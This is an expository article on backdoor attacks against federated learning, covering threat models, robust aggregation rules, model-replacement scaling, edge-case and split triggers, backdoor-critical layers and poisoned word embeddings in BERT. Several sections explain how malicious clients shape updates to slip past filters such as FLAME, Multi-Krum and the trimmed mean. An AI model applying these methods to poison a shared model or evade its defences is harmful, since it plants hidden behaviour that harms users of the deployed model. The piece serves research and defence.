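# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and the filtering of updates one parameter at a time

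## What does the server see in federated learning, and what is a backdoor?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each participant, or client, trains the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model outputs. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method with mobile phones in mind, because the photographs and messages on them are good training data but often too private to collect. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, cite its use in next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

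Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check how a client produced its update. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, which is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. A natural remedy is to compare the clients' values for each parameter separately and discard the extremes. Whether this removes a backdoor depends on how the backdoor appears in the updates the server receives.

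### A training round

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to a random selection of clients. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors on its own $n_k$ examples, and ends with parameters $w_t^k$. It then returns its update, $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$, a vector with one entry, or coordinate, for each parameter. The server combines the updates, adds the result to $w_t$, and begins the next round.

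The standard way of combining them is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the server sets. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the average of the clients' models, weighted toward clients with more examples. Work on attacks often gives every client the same weight instead. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset.

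The server therefore receives a very long list of numbers from each client. One of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, so every update to it has that many entries. In some deployments the server sees even less, because a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation hides each client's update and reveals only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) stress in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this prevents the server from spotting an anomalous update or tracing it to a sender. Most filters need the individual updates, so Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assume in *BackFed*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, that the server receives them unencoded.

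Even when the server can see each client's update vector, it has trouble telling which ones are suspicious, because client data are heterogeneous. A phone holds one person's photographs and reflects one person's writing style, and the amount of data varies greatly from user to user. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models tend to overfit their small datasets and drift away from the shared model. Their parameters differ considerably, and averaging balances out these differences. Researchers reproduce the effect by splitting handwriting samples by writer, or by dividing the classes of a standard image collection among clients in unequal random proportions. An unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

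### Backdoors and the tests that miss them

Triggers predate attacks on federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the attacker's chosen output.

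*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text model that suggests one particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". Natural triggers like this phrase are called semantic, and they also exist for images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels purple cars as birds. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything once the model is in use, because any user who photographs a purple car sets off the backdoor.

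Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 200 test photographs show a stop sign with the sticker and the model calls 190 of them speed limits, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model that performs badly in general is unlikely to be deployed. Nguyen and colleagues write the ideal as a condition on the backdoored model $G'$ and the clean model $G$:

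$$f(G',x) = \begin{cases} c' \neq f(G,x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger} \\ f(G,x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f(G,x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$ and $c'$ is the attacker's choice.

The second line means that the two models agree on every input without the trigger. They therefore score the same on any clean test set, however large, so testing on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Real attacks come close to this. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020), malicious clients stamped a small plus sign on pictures of sandals and labeled them as sneakers. Under federated averaging, the attack lowered clean accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.4%, but it raised the share of stamped sandals classified as sneakers from 1% to 100%.

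To get that last figure, the researchers stamped copies of the test images, which they could do because they had designed the stamp. A server's operator doesn't know what stamp to use. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as a car being purple, a clean test set may include a few examples by chance, but too few among thousands of pictures to change the average accuracy much. Attacks that ruin the model are much easier to notice because clean accuracy drops.

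A backdoor's success rate also has to be compared with the error rate when no attacker is present. In a second experiment by Ozdayi and colleagues, on handwritten digits with heterogeneous data, the model classified 21.1% of stamped ones as sevens without any attack. A defence that leaves a success rate of 20% on that task has, for practical purposes, removed the backdoor.

### What the attacker controls

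The usual threat model gives the attacker complete control over some clients and none over the rest of the system, including the server's aggregation rule and the honest clients' training. In the model Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses a compromised client's training data, decides how the client trains, can edit the resulting parameters before sending them, and can change approach from round to round. A poisoned update can therefore be any vector, not only one produced by honest training on bad data.

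*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the common assumption that malicious clients are a minority, with $m \leq \lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ of them out of $n$ clients. Many experiments use far fewer, and Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10% of all clients. Because the server picks clients at random, a minority overall can still make up half or more of the clients in a single round. In Dao and colleagues' main image set-up, the attacker has 10 clients out of 100 and the server draws 10 per round, so on average one malicious client takes part. The chance that at least half of a round's clients are malicious is about 1 in 1,500. Over the 300 rounds of the attack, the chance of at least one such round is roughly 18%, so a rule that relies on an honest majority may fail once or twice even against a modest attacker.

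Researchers disagree more about what each side knows. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. Nguyen and colleagues assume the attacker knows both the rule and any defences in place. Fenaux and colleagues go furthest, letting the attacker read all the honest updates before submitting its own. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and shapes the update to pass it.

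The server does not see client data, but some defences assume that it has a small clean dataset for the same task. Dao and colleagues reject this assumption as contrary to the privacy purpose of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues accept it if the dataset is only a few percent of the total training data, and suggest getting the data from public sources or volunteers. The dataset gives the server something to compare updates against, though it contains no triggers.

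### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the average that treat each coordinate on its own. The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter, the median of the clients' values. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages what is left:

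$$\text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i \in U_j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $j$, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values survive the trimming for that parameter. Cao and colleagues add that $k$ should be at least the number of malicious clients, which is possible only if they are fewer than half.

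An invented example illustrates both rules. Five clients send updates to a model with three parameters. Clients A to D are honest, and E sends two extreme values and one ordinary one. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1 | 9 | −2 |
| Client B | 2 | 4 | −7 |
| Client C | 7 | 8 | −1 |
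| Client D | 3 | 3 | −9 |
| Client E | 40 | −30 | −3 |
| Mean of all five | 10.6 | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 5 | −4 |
| Mean of A to D only | 3.25 | 6 | −4.75 |

Client E pulls the plain mean far off for the first parameter and flips its sign for the second. The median and the trimmed mean stay within the range of the honest values. The sorted values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 40, so the median is 3 and the trimmed mean is the average of 2, 3 and 7.

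Neither the median vector, (3, 4, −3), nor the trimmed mean, (4, 5, −4), matches any client's update. The median's first entry comes from D, its second from B and its third from E. Both rules treat each column separately, so E's absurd values for the first two parameters do not affect how its third value is treated. That value, −3, is the middle one in its column and becomes the median. In the same column, the trimmed mean discards two honest values, −9 and −1, and keeps E's.

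The last row shows that neither rule recovers the mean of the honest clients, because each discards honest values along with hostile ones. This is a drawback even without attackers, and it can matter more when the honest clients disagree more. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite evidence that median-type rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models on heterogeneous data.

### Rules that judge a whole update

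Other defences assess each client's complete vector by its length, its direction or its distance from the other clients' vectors. Several of these defences appear repeatedly in the literature on backdoors.

- Krum, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, adopts the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours; Multi-Krum averages the several updates that score best on the same measure.
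- The geometric median, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted so that it can run under secure aggregation, is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Norm clipping with noise, which Sun and colleagues tested, shrinks any update longer than a set limit and adds a little random noise to the result.
- FLTrust, from Cao and colleagues, has the server compute an update of its own on a small clean dataset, rescales every client's update to the same length, and weights each by how well its direction agrees with the server's.
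- FLAME, from Nguyen and colleagues, groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest and adds noise.

For the table above, Krum returns B's update, (2, 4, −7), unchanged. Multi-Krum, set to average the best four updates, returns exactly the honest mean because it excludes E's whole row, including the harmless-looking −3. E is easy to exclude because its update is so far from all the others.

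### What the rules were designed to do

The median and the trimmed mean entered this field as protection against training failure rather than backdoors. Yin and colleagues wanted training to converge, that is, to settle on parameters with low error, even if some machines were Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may crash, malfunction or send anything at all. Blanchard and colleagues had the same aim with Krum. They proved that under any weighted average, a single hostile machine can make the result equal any vector and can therefore prevent convergence. A backdoored model has still learned its task well, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe such rules as ensuring "convergence (but not integrity)".

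Yin and colleagues' guarantees assume that every machine draws its data from the same distribution, which is not true of phones. The guarantees bound the final model's error on that distribution, where triggers are rare or absent. Yin and colleagues also show that, for a standard class of problems, no algorithm can push the error below a level that includes a term proportional to the share of hostile machines, so some of those machines' influence always remains.

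In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure this leftover influence as a ratio of two quantities. The first is the squared distance between a rule's output and the mean of the honest updates. The second is the spread of the honest updates, which is their average squared distance from that mean. With $f$ hostile clients out of $n$, the worst-case ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for every robust rule, which is one third for 4 hostile clients out of 20. The same ratio allows a larger absolute error when honest clients disagree more, so heterogeneous data give an attacker more room. The ratio measures only distance and does not measure how the resulting model treats an input that carries a trigger.

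## How does a poisoned update plant a trigger in the shared model?

A malicious client can plant a backdoor by following the normal training procedure on altered data. It adds the trigger to some of its examples, changes their labels to the output it wants, and mixes them with ordinary, correctly labeled examples. Training then searches for parameters $w$ that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_{\text{ordinary}} \ell\big(f(w,x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{triggered}} \ell\big(f(w,x),\,c'\big)$$

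Here $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction, $y$ is the correct label and $c'$ is the attacker's chosen output. The resulting update is a single vector that serves both tasks.

The ordinary examples disguise the attack and also teach the model to give the attacker's output only when the trigger is present. If every example carries the trigger, the easiest way for the model to fit them is to give the attacker's output for everything. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, saw this happen with handwritten digits. The model labeled every image as the target digit, and clean accuracy fell to about 10%. A client can make the trigger easier to distinguish by training on matched pairs. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces. Their malicious clients trained on each photograph with and without the sunglasses,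 so that the sunglasses were the only consistent difference between images with the normal label and images with the attacker's.

### Why a single poisoned update fades

If a malicious client is one of ten equally weighted clients in a round, the server adds only a tenth of its update to the model. Honest clients' updates in later rounds gradually overwrite that contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare this fading to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it trains on a new one. They found that data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant a backdoor at all.

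A malicious client can make up for the dilution by participating repeatedly. In an idealized case, it aims for the same backdoored model every round and the honest updates cancel out. One malicious client among ten then moves the shared model a tenth of the remaining distance each round, covering about 90% of the original distance in 22 rounds. Two among eight need only eight rounds. The true number is higher because real honest updates counteract the backdoor, but the calculation shows why the attacker's share of the participants matters so much. Sun and colleagues likewise report that, without defences, the attack's success depends largely on the fraction of clients that are malicious.

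Herath and colleagues used eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Under federated averaging, plain data poisoning reached attack success rates of 77% to 97%, without the malicious clients enlarging their updates. This set-up favors the attacker, because in a system with thousands of phones, a malicious client might wait a long time between the rounds it is selected for.

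### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed model replacement for an attacker who may get only one chance. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and then works out which update would make the server's average equal $X$. With $m$ equally weighted clients in the round, one of them malicious, federated averaging gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\Big(\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big)$$

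Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{m}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{m}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The attacker usually can't see the honest updates, so it drops the last term and sends $\frac{m}{\eta}(X - w_t)$. This is the ordinary poisoned update multiplied by $\frac{m}{\eta}$, which cancels the server's division. With ten clients and $\eta = 1$, the factor is 10. In both tasks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, it was 100.

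Putting the approximate update back into the averaging rule shows how far the attacker misses:

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The new model is $X$ plus the honest clients' usual contribution. Late in training this contribution is small, because honest updates mostly reflect quirks of local data and cancel one another. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates add up and soon overwrite the backdoor. In a word-prediction task, backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after about 1,000 rounds tended to last.

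With model replacement, one malicious client raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% in a single round, without reducing accuracy on the main task. The image test was narrow, using 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs that the attacker had not trained on. When the attack was repeated, model replacement needed far fewer compromised clients than data poisoning. In the image task, it did as well with 1% of the clients as data poisoning did with 20%.

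How long a backdoor lasted depended on which parameters honest clients changed afterwards. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. When the trigger sentence was rare, honest training seldom changed the parameters the backdoor depended on. The success rate of the image backdoors dropped after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's small training steps, which led to a backdoored model close to the current one but surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps, which first moved the shared model away from that point and later back toward backdoored models.

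### The cost of a long update

Multiplying an update by $m/\eta$ multiplies its length and every coordinate by that factor. In a round of ten clients with $\eta = 1$, an update that was about as long as an honest one becomes ten times as long. Many of its values then fall far outside the range of the honest ones, where a median or trimmed mean would discard them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, although they object that it reduces accuracy.

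Scaling can also damage the model. When Xie and colleagues used a scaling factor of 110 on a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack. It recovered over later rounds, but an operator who tested the model after every round would almost certainly notice the drop.

The length needed also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", using a scaled update of length 53.3. The length rose to 89.5 when the ending was the much rarer word "palatable" and fell to 37.3 when it was the common word "amazing". Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" in the original sentence cut the length to 26.7. A rare trigger followed by a common word therefore needs the smallest change, since the training data contains little that contradicts it.

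An attacker who expects the server to inspect updates can build the inspection into its own training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replace the usual training objective with

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on ordinary and triggered examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server, for example by its distance from the current shared model. With $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection. Lowering $\alpha$ gives a less conspicuous update and usually a weaker backdoor. For some trigger sentences, the researchers could not get full success while staying close to the shared model, because the average with honest updates destroyed the backdoor.

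If the server rejects updates longer than $\delta$, one client can move the shared model by at most $\eta\delta/m$ per round, so the attacker must use more rounds or more clients. In the word-prediction task, five malicious clients in a round of 100 split the attack among themselves, kept their updates within the normal range of lengths, and still reached about 50% success.

When malicious clients are always present, hiding the attack may barely reduce its effectiveness. The attack by Herath and colleagues penalizes distance from the shared model and pushes the network's internal representations of the paired photographs apart. Under federated averaging it reached success rates of 81% to 100%, slightly better than plain poisoning in the same tests. Small steps were enough with a quarter of the participants malicious in every round.

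### Triggers that honest clients rarely see

Honest training removes a backdoor most directly when honest clients hold inputs with the trigger and label them correctly. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that hardly anyone else has, which Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) call edge cases in *Attack of the Tails*. In a $p$-edge-case set, every input $x$ has probability $P(x) \leq p$ for some small $p$. The paper excludes $p = 0$ because a server can more easily detect inputs that lie completely outside the data distribution.

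In the image task, the malicious client labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In the digit task, it takes sevens from old Swedish church records, written in a style that is uncommon in the main dataset, and labels them as ones. A text classifier learns to treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Like the purple cars, these are semantic triggers. A model without the backdoor would probably classify such inputs correctly, so the attack harms ordinary users who have unusual data.

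Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already arranged for only the attacker to hold the images with the backdoor feature. They noticed that a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls outlasted one for green cars, and guessed that green cars were closer to the honest clients' data. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by giving some of the edge cases, correctly labeled, to honest clients. The attacker held all, half or 10% of the edge cases, depending on the version of the experiment. Across five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of them. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half, so an attacker doesn't need exclusive access to the trigger.

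Data poisoning with edge cases could succeed without enlarging the update. Less frequent attacks worked more slowly, but the backdoor still built up if training ran long enough. Wang and colleagues blame earlier failures of data poisoning partly on too few edge cases in the attacker's training data. Training on edge cases alone also gave a weak attack, so the attacker's data needed other examples too.

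Wang and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why a small change to the model can be enough. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a slight alteration that makes an unmodified model give the wrong answer. Take one layer of the network with weights $W$, and let $h$ be the layer's input when the model processes a given example. The attacker looks for a change $D$ to the weights that satisfies

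$$D h = 0 \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad D h = W e \text{ for edge cases}$$

where $e$ is the shift in $h$ that an adversarial alteration would cause. The altered weights $W + D$ then treat an unaltered edge case exactly as $W$ would treat the adversarial version, and they leave the ordinary examples alone. If the layer inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have solutions, and the shortest one obeys

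$$\|D\| \leq \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{edge}}}}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial alteration, $N_{\text{edge}}$ is the number of edge cases, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of layer inputs. $\rho$ is close to zero when some of the inputs are nearly redundant. A model that small alterations can easily fool can therefore acquire a backdoor through a small change in its weights.

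A matching lower bound grows as the edge cases get closer to ordinary examples inside the network, because the same weights must produce different outputs for nearly identical inputs. This agrees with the experiments on rare triggers. However, the theorem covers only a fixed set of examples, and it shows that a suitable change exists but not that local training will find it.

### Giving each client a piece of the trigger

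An attacker with several clients can also split the trigger among them. Xie and colleagues introduced this method, the distributed backdoor attack, using a trigger of four short white bars near the corner of an image. Each of four malicious clients trains on images that carry just one of the bars and the attacker's chosen label. At test time, the attacker puts all four bars on the same image.

In their experiments, splitting the trigger among clients worked much better than giving the complete trigger to a single client. Fifty rounds after the attack on a digit classifier, the split version still succeeded on 89% of triggered images, compared with 21% for the single client. The malicious updates were also closer to the geometric median of all updates, which suggested that splitting made an attack harder to filter. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor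 Attacks in Federated Learning*, still describe splitting as a way to make each client's update less abnormal.

But the comparison differed in the number of attackers as well as in whether the trigger was split. Xie and colleagues compared four attackers with one, keeping the total number of trigger pixels about equal. In the digit experiment, the four clients injected scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single client injected one only in round 18. In a test reported in an appendix, the single client attacks as many times as the group, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. In one version of this test, splitting the trigger worked better on loan records and digits, while the complete trigger worked better on the two collections of photographs. Xie and colleagues note that this comparison isn't entirely fair either, because one client attacks several times.

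In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks. None compared a split trigger with a complete trigger delivered by the same attackers, so Lian, Zeng and Wang ran that comparison as part of 875 training runs. Their main set-ups were one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers who all used the complete trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. The runs were paired, so every set-up had the same clients with the same data, and the server selected the clients in the same order.

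Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the attack success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gains came with 14 attackers; with four, the largest gain was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the malicious clients' training time was tuned equally for both versions. Without that tuning, splitting lowered success by up to 56 points on small image networks, because Lian and colleagues had chosen the training time to suit the complete trigger and the model needed longer to learn the pieces.

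They also repeated the original experiment with scaled updates, this time on photographs. After 100 honest rounds, the attack success rate was 8.5 points higher with four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger than with one attacker who injected once, which reproduces the reported advantage. With four attackers who each used the complete trigger, it was 22.8 points higher. One attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers who used the complete trigger. Most of the advantage attributed to splitting the trigger therefore came from the extra injections.

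Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. The table shows the effect for two network designs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each figure is the difference in percentage points, after 100 honest rounds, between the success rate when four attackers each used one piece and the rate when all four used the complete trigger. A positive figure means splitting helped.

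| Placement of the four pieces | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels apart, as in the original attack | −9.6 | −16.5 |
| 8 pixels apart | +3.8 | – |
| At the four corners of the image | +16.6 | +10.0 |

This conflicts with the finding by Xie and colleagues that pieces in the four corners worked poorly. They suggested that the network could not connect patterns so far apart. The conflict might arise because Xie and colleagues used scaled updates and measured the split attack on its own, while Lian and colleagues left the updates unscaled and compared each split trigger with a complete one in the same layout. Lian and colleagues added their corner runs after seeing their main findings, and repeated each set-up five times. These runs don't yet show whether the distance between the pieces or their position near the edges makes the difference.

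Splitting the trigger also seems to plant several triggers that each work fairly well alone, rather than one that the shared model assembles from the pieces. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. No model needed all four pieces before it responded. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could therefore overlook a piece that still works.

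Splitting the trigger also did not help the updates pass the filters that Lian and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, the complete trigger had success rates of 9% to 28% and the split trigger 3% to 9%. All three filters act on whole updates, and the study did not test the median or the trimmed mean.

### Pieces of a trigger and parameters of a model

The distributed attack divides the trigger's pixels among clients, but each client still trains the whole model. A client that trains on the top-left bar returns an update with a value for every parameter, and so does a client that trains on the bottom-right bar. Both train the network to give the same output, so their updates may well push some of the same parameters in the same direction. Xie and colleagues found signs of this when they tested FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates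 resemble one another. On photographs, FoolsGold gave most of the clients with separate pieces less weight than a lone attacker with the complete trigger, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the shared target label.

The number of malicious clients is a poor guide to how many parameters a backdoor changes. One client with a complete trigger can change every parameter slightly or a few parameters a lot, and in some attacks it chooses which ones to change. Several clients using the same complete trigger can also agree on small changes, each within the range that a trimmed mean accepts.

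## Is a backdoor stored in many parameters or in a few?

The answer depends on whether one counts all the parameters an attack changes, only those whose changes the backdoor needs to work, or only those whose new values look unlike the honest clients' values. These counts can differ widely. Ordinary data poisoning changes nearly every parameter, but the backdoor may need only a small part of that change, and most of the malicious client's values may still look normal.

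A backdoor can be stored in a single parameter. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by flipping one bit of one weight in a computer's memory. The attack success rate averaged 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%. They first looked for a weight that flipping one bit would change substantially, then computed a faint image pattern that sends a strong signal through that weight. The order mattered because a trigger chosen in advance might not activate the altered weight.

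This attack took place outside federated learning, on a machine that was already running the model. A federated client that tried the same thing would send an update with one conspicuous value, and a coordinate-wise median would discard it. So a backdoor that needs very few parameters isn't necessarily hard to filter, because each of those parameters may have to change a lot.

### Swapping layers between two models

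A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each with its own parameters. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, used this structure to find out where a backdoor sits. They trained a model on clean data, then trained a copy further on poisoned data, which gave them two models with identical layouts. For each layer $l$, they put the clean version into the poisoned model and measured the loss in attack success rate (ASR):

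$$\text{loss}_l = \text{ASR}(\text{poisoned model}) - \text{ASR}(\text{poisoned model with clean layer } l)$$

Next they copied poisoned layers into the clean model one after another, starting with the layer that had caused the largest loss, until the clean model's attack success rate came close to the poisoned model's. They call the copied layers backdoor-critical. The first step finds layers that the backdoor depends on in the poisoned model, and the second checks that those layers are enough to give a clean model the backdoor.

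In a five-layer network that classified pictures of clothing, only one layer passed both tests. Replacing any other layer left the backdoor working, and copying all the other layers into the clean model did not transfer it. But that one layer holds about 98% of the network's parameters, calculated from the layer sizes that Zhuang and colleagues list, so the experiment does not show that the backdoor is stored in only a few parameters.

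In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, the share of layers critical to the backdoor depended on the trigger. It was about 9% for a fixed pattern, 41% (17 layers) for a trigger that varied from image to image, and 7% (three layers) for an Instagram-style photo filter. Training for a long time with small steps raised the number of critical layers from about five to ten, out of 62 when weights and biases count as separate layers. The critical layers were much the same whatever the starting weights.

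For fixed patterns, ResNet-18's critical layers always included the last one, which has only 5,120 weights and turns the network's internal features into scores for the ten classes. The others were convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. Critical layers tended to lie deep in the network, where the largest convolutional layers each have about 2.4 million of the model's roughly 11 million weights. Layers can therefore differ several hundredfold in size, so the number of critical layers doesn't show how many parameters they contain.

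Backdoors were less concentrated in text models. In BERT and DistilBERT, two widely used language models, fewer than a quarter of all layers were critical, but these made up about half of the layers that hold weights. The final layer was not critical. In a smaller word-prediction model, the only critical layer was the encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers.

#### What the critical layers add to an attack

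A malicious client can run the same search on its own data, poison only the critical layers, and fill the rest of its update with values typical of honest training. Zhuang and colleagues tested this attack with ten clients per round, one of them malicious, and a server that filtered the updates with FLAME. For comparison, they also tested poisoning the same number of other layers, chosen at random.

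| Model | Critical layers poisoned | Other layers poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 46.5% |

These are attack success rates. FLAME accepted nearly all the malicious updates in both versions, so the difference came from the choice of layers and not from the filter. But the ResNet-18 result shows that a backdoor can also form outside the critical layers, with about half the success rate. The attack also kept working when the researchers removed 60% of the critical layers from its target list. A backdoor seems to form most easily in the critical layers, though other layers can partly substitute for them.

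An update that poisoned few parameters could still be detected. Zhuang and colleagues also tested an older attack that rewrites a narrow path through the network, about 3% of the parameters. It succeeded on about 97% of triggered images under federated averaging, but on less than 5% under FLAME and Multi-Krum, because the changes along the path were so large that the whole update stood out.

They then tried to detect their own attack by applying Multi-Krum to each layer separately. ResNet-18's last layer was easy to tell apart from the honest clients' versions, but the critical convolutional layers hardly deviated. The backdoor still succeeded on 52% to 95% of triggered images, depending on the model and on how much the clients' data differed. In this case, many parameters carried the backdoor, but only a small, recognisable group looked suspicious.

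Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) improved the attack in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*. A poisoned layer is trained alongside other poisoned layers, so it receives different signals once it is inserted into a clean model. To adapt the inserted layers, the malicious client freezes the clean ones and trains the inserted ones a little longer. Against the median, this reached 93% success on ResNet-18 and 95% on VGG-19. Against the trimmed mean, it reached 96% and 94%.

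In the same tests, ordinary data poisoning of the whole model succeeded on 66% to 71% of triggered images under the median and the trimmed mean, against 71% and 75% under federated averaging. So the two rules barely hindered the backdoor even when the attacker didn't choose layers. Targeting the critical layers made the backdoor stronger, but it got past these rules without that targeting. Small differences between these figures mean little, since Foroughi and colleagues report best runs and their results for ordinary poisoning under federated averaging match averages that Zhuang and colleagues had published.

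### Changing the vector of one word

A text model can store a backdoor in far fewer parameters, because a word's embedding vector affects the output only when that word appears in the input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used this property in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* to put an entire backdoor into one vector.

They chose a rare string of letters as the trigger and inserted it into many sentences. They then trained the model to give the attacker's chosen label for all of them while allowing only the trigger's vector to change:

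$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x + \text{trigger};\, v),\, c'\big)$$

Here $v$ is the trigger's vector, and $\ell$ and $c'$ are again the error and the attacker's chosen output. The formula needs no term for ordinary sentences, because a sentence without the trigger never uses $v$ and the model treats it exactly as before.

In BERT, the vector has 768 entries in a model of about 110 million parameters. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the modified model gave the attacker's label to every sentence containing the trigger, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%. The attack worked just as well when Yang and colleagues trained the vector on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Training the whole model on that text reduced clean accuracy to 62%.

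*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) applied the method to federated learning. The malicious client first trains honestly on its own data and then adjusts only the vectors of the trigger words. Honest clients almost never have these words in their data, so their updates to the vectors are close to zero. Averaging shrinks the malicious change, but the honest updates barely counteract it, in that round or later.

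Their server also used momentum, which carries part of each round's change into later rounds. At their momentum setting, the carried-over changes add up to ten times the original average if no other client moves the vector, which eventually cancels the division by ten clients. These conditions strongly favor the attacker, and a single malicious client among 100 was enough to implant the backdoor. On newsgroup posts, with strongly heterogeneous data, the final success rate was about 91%.

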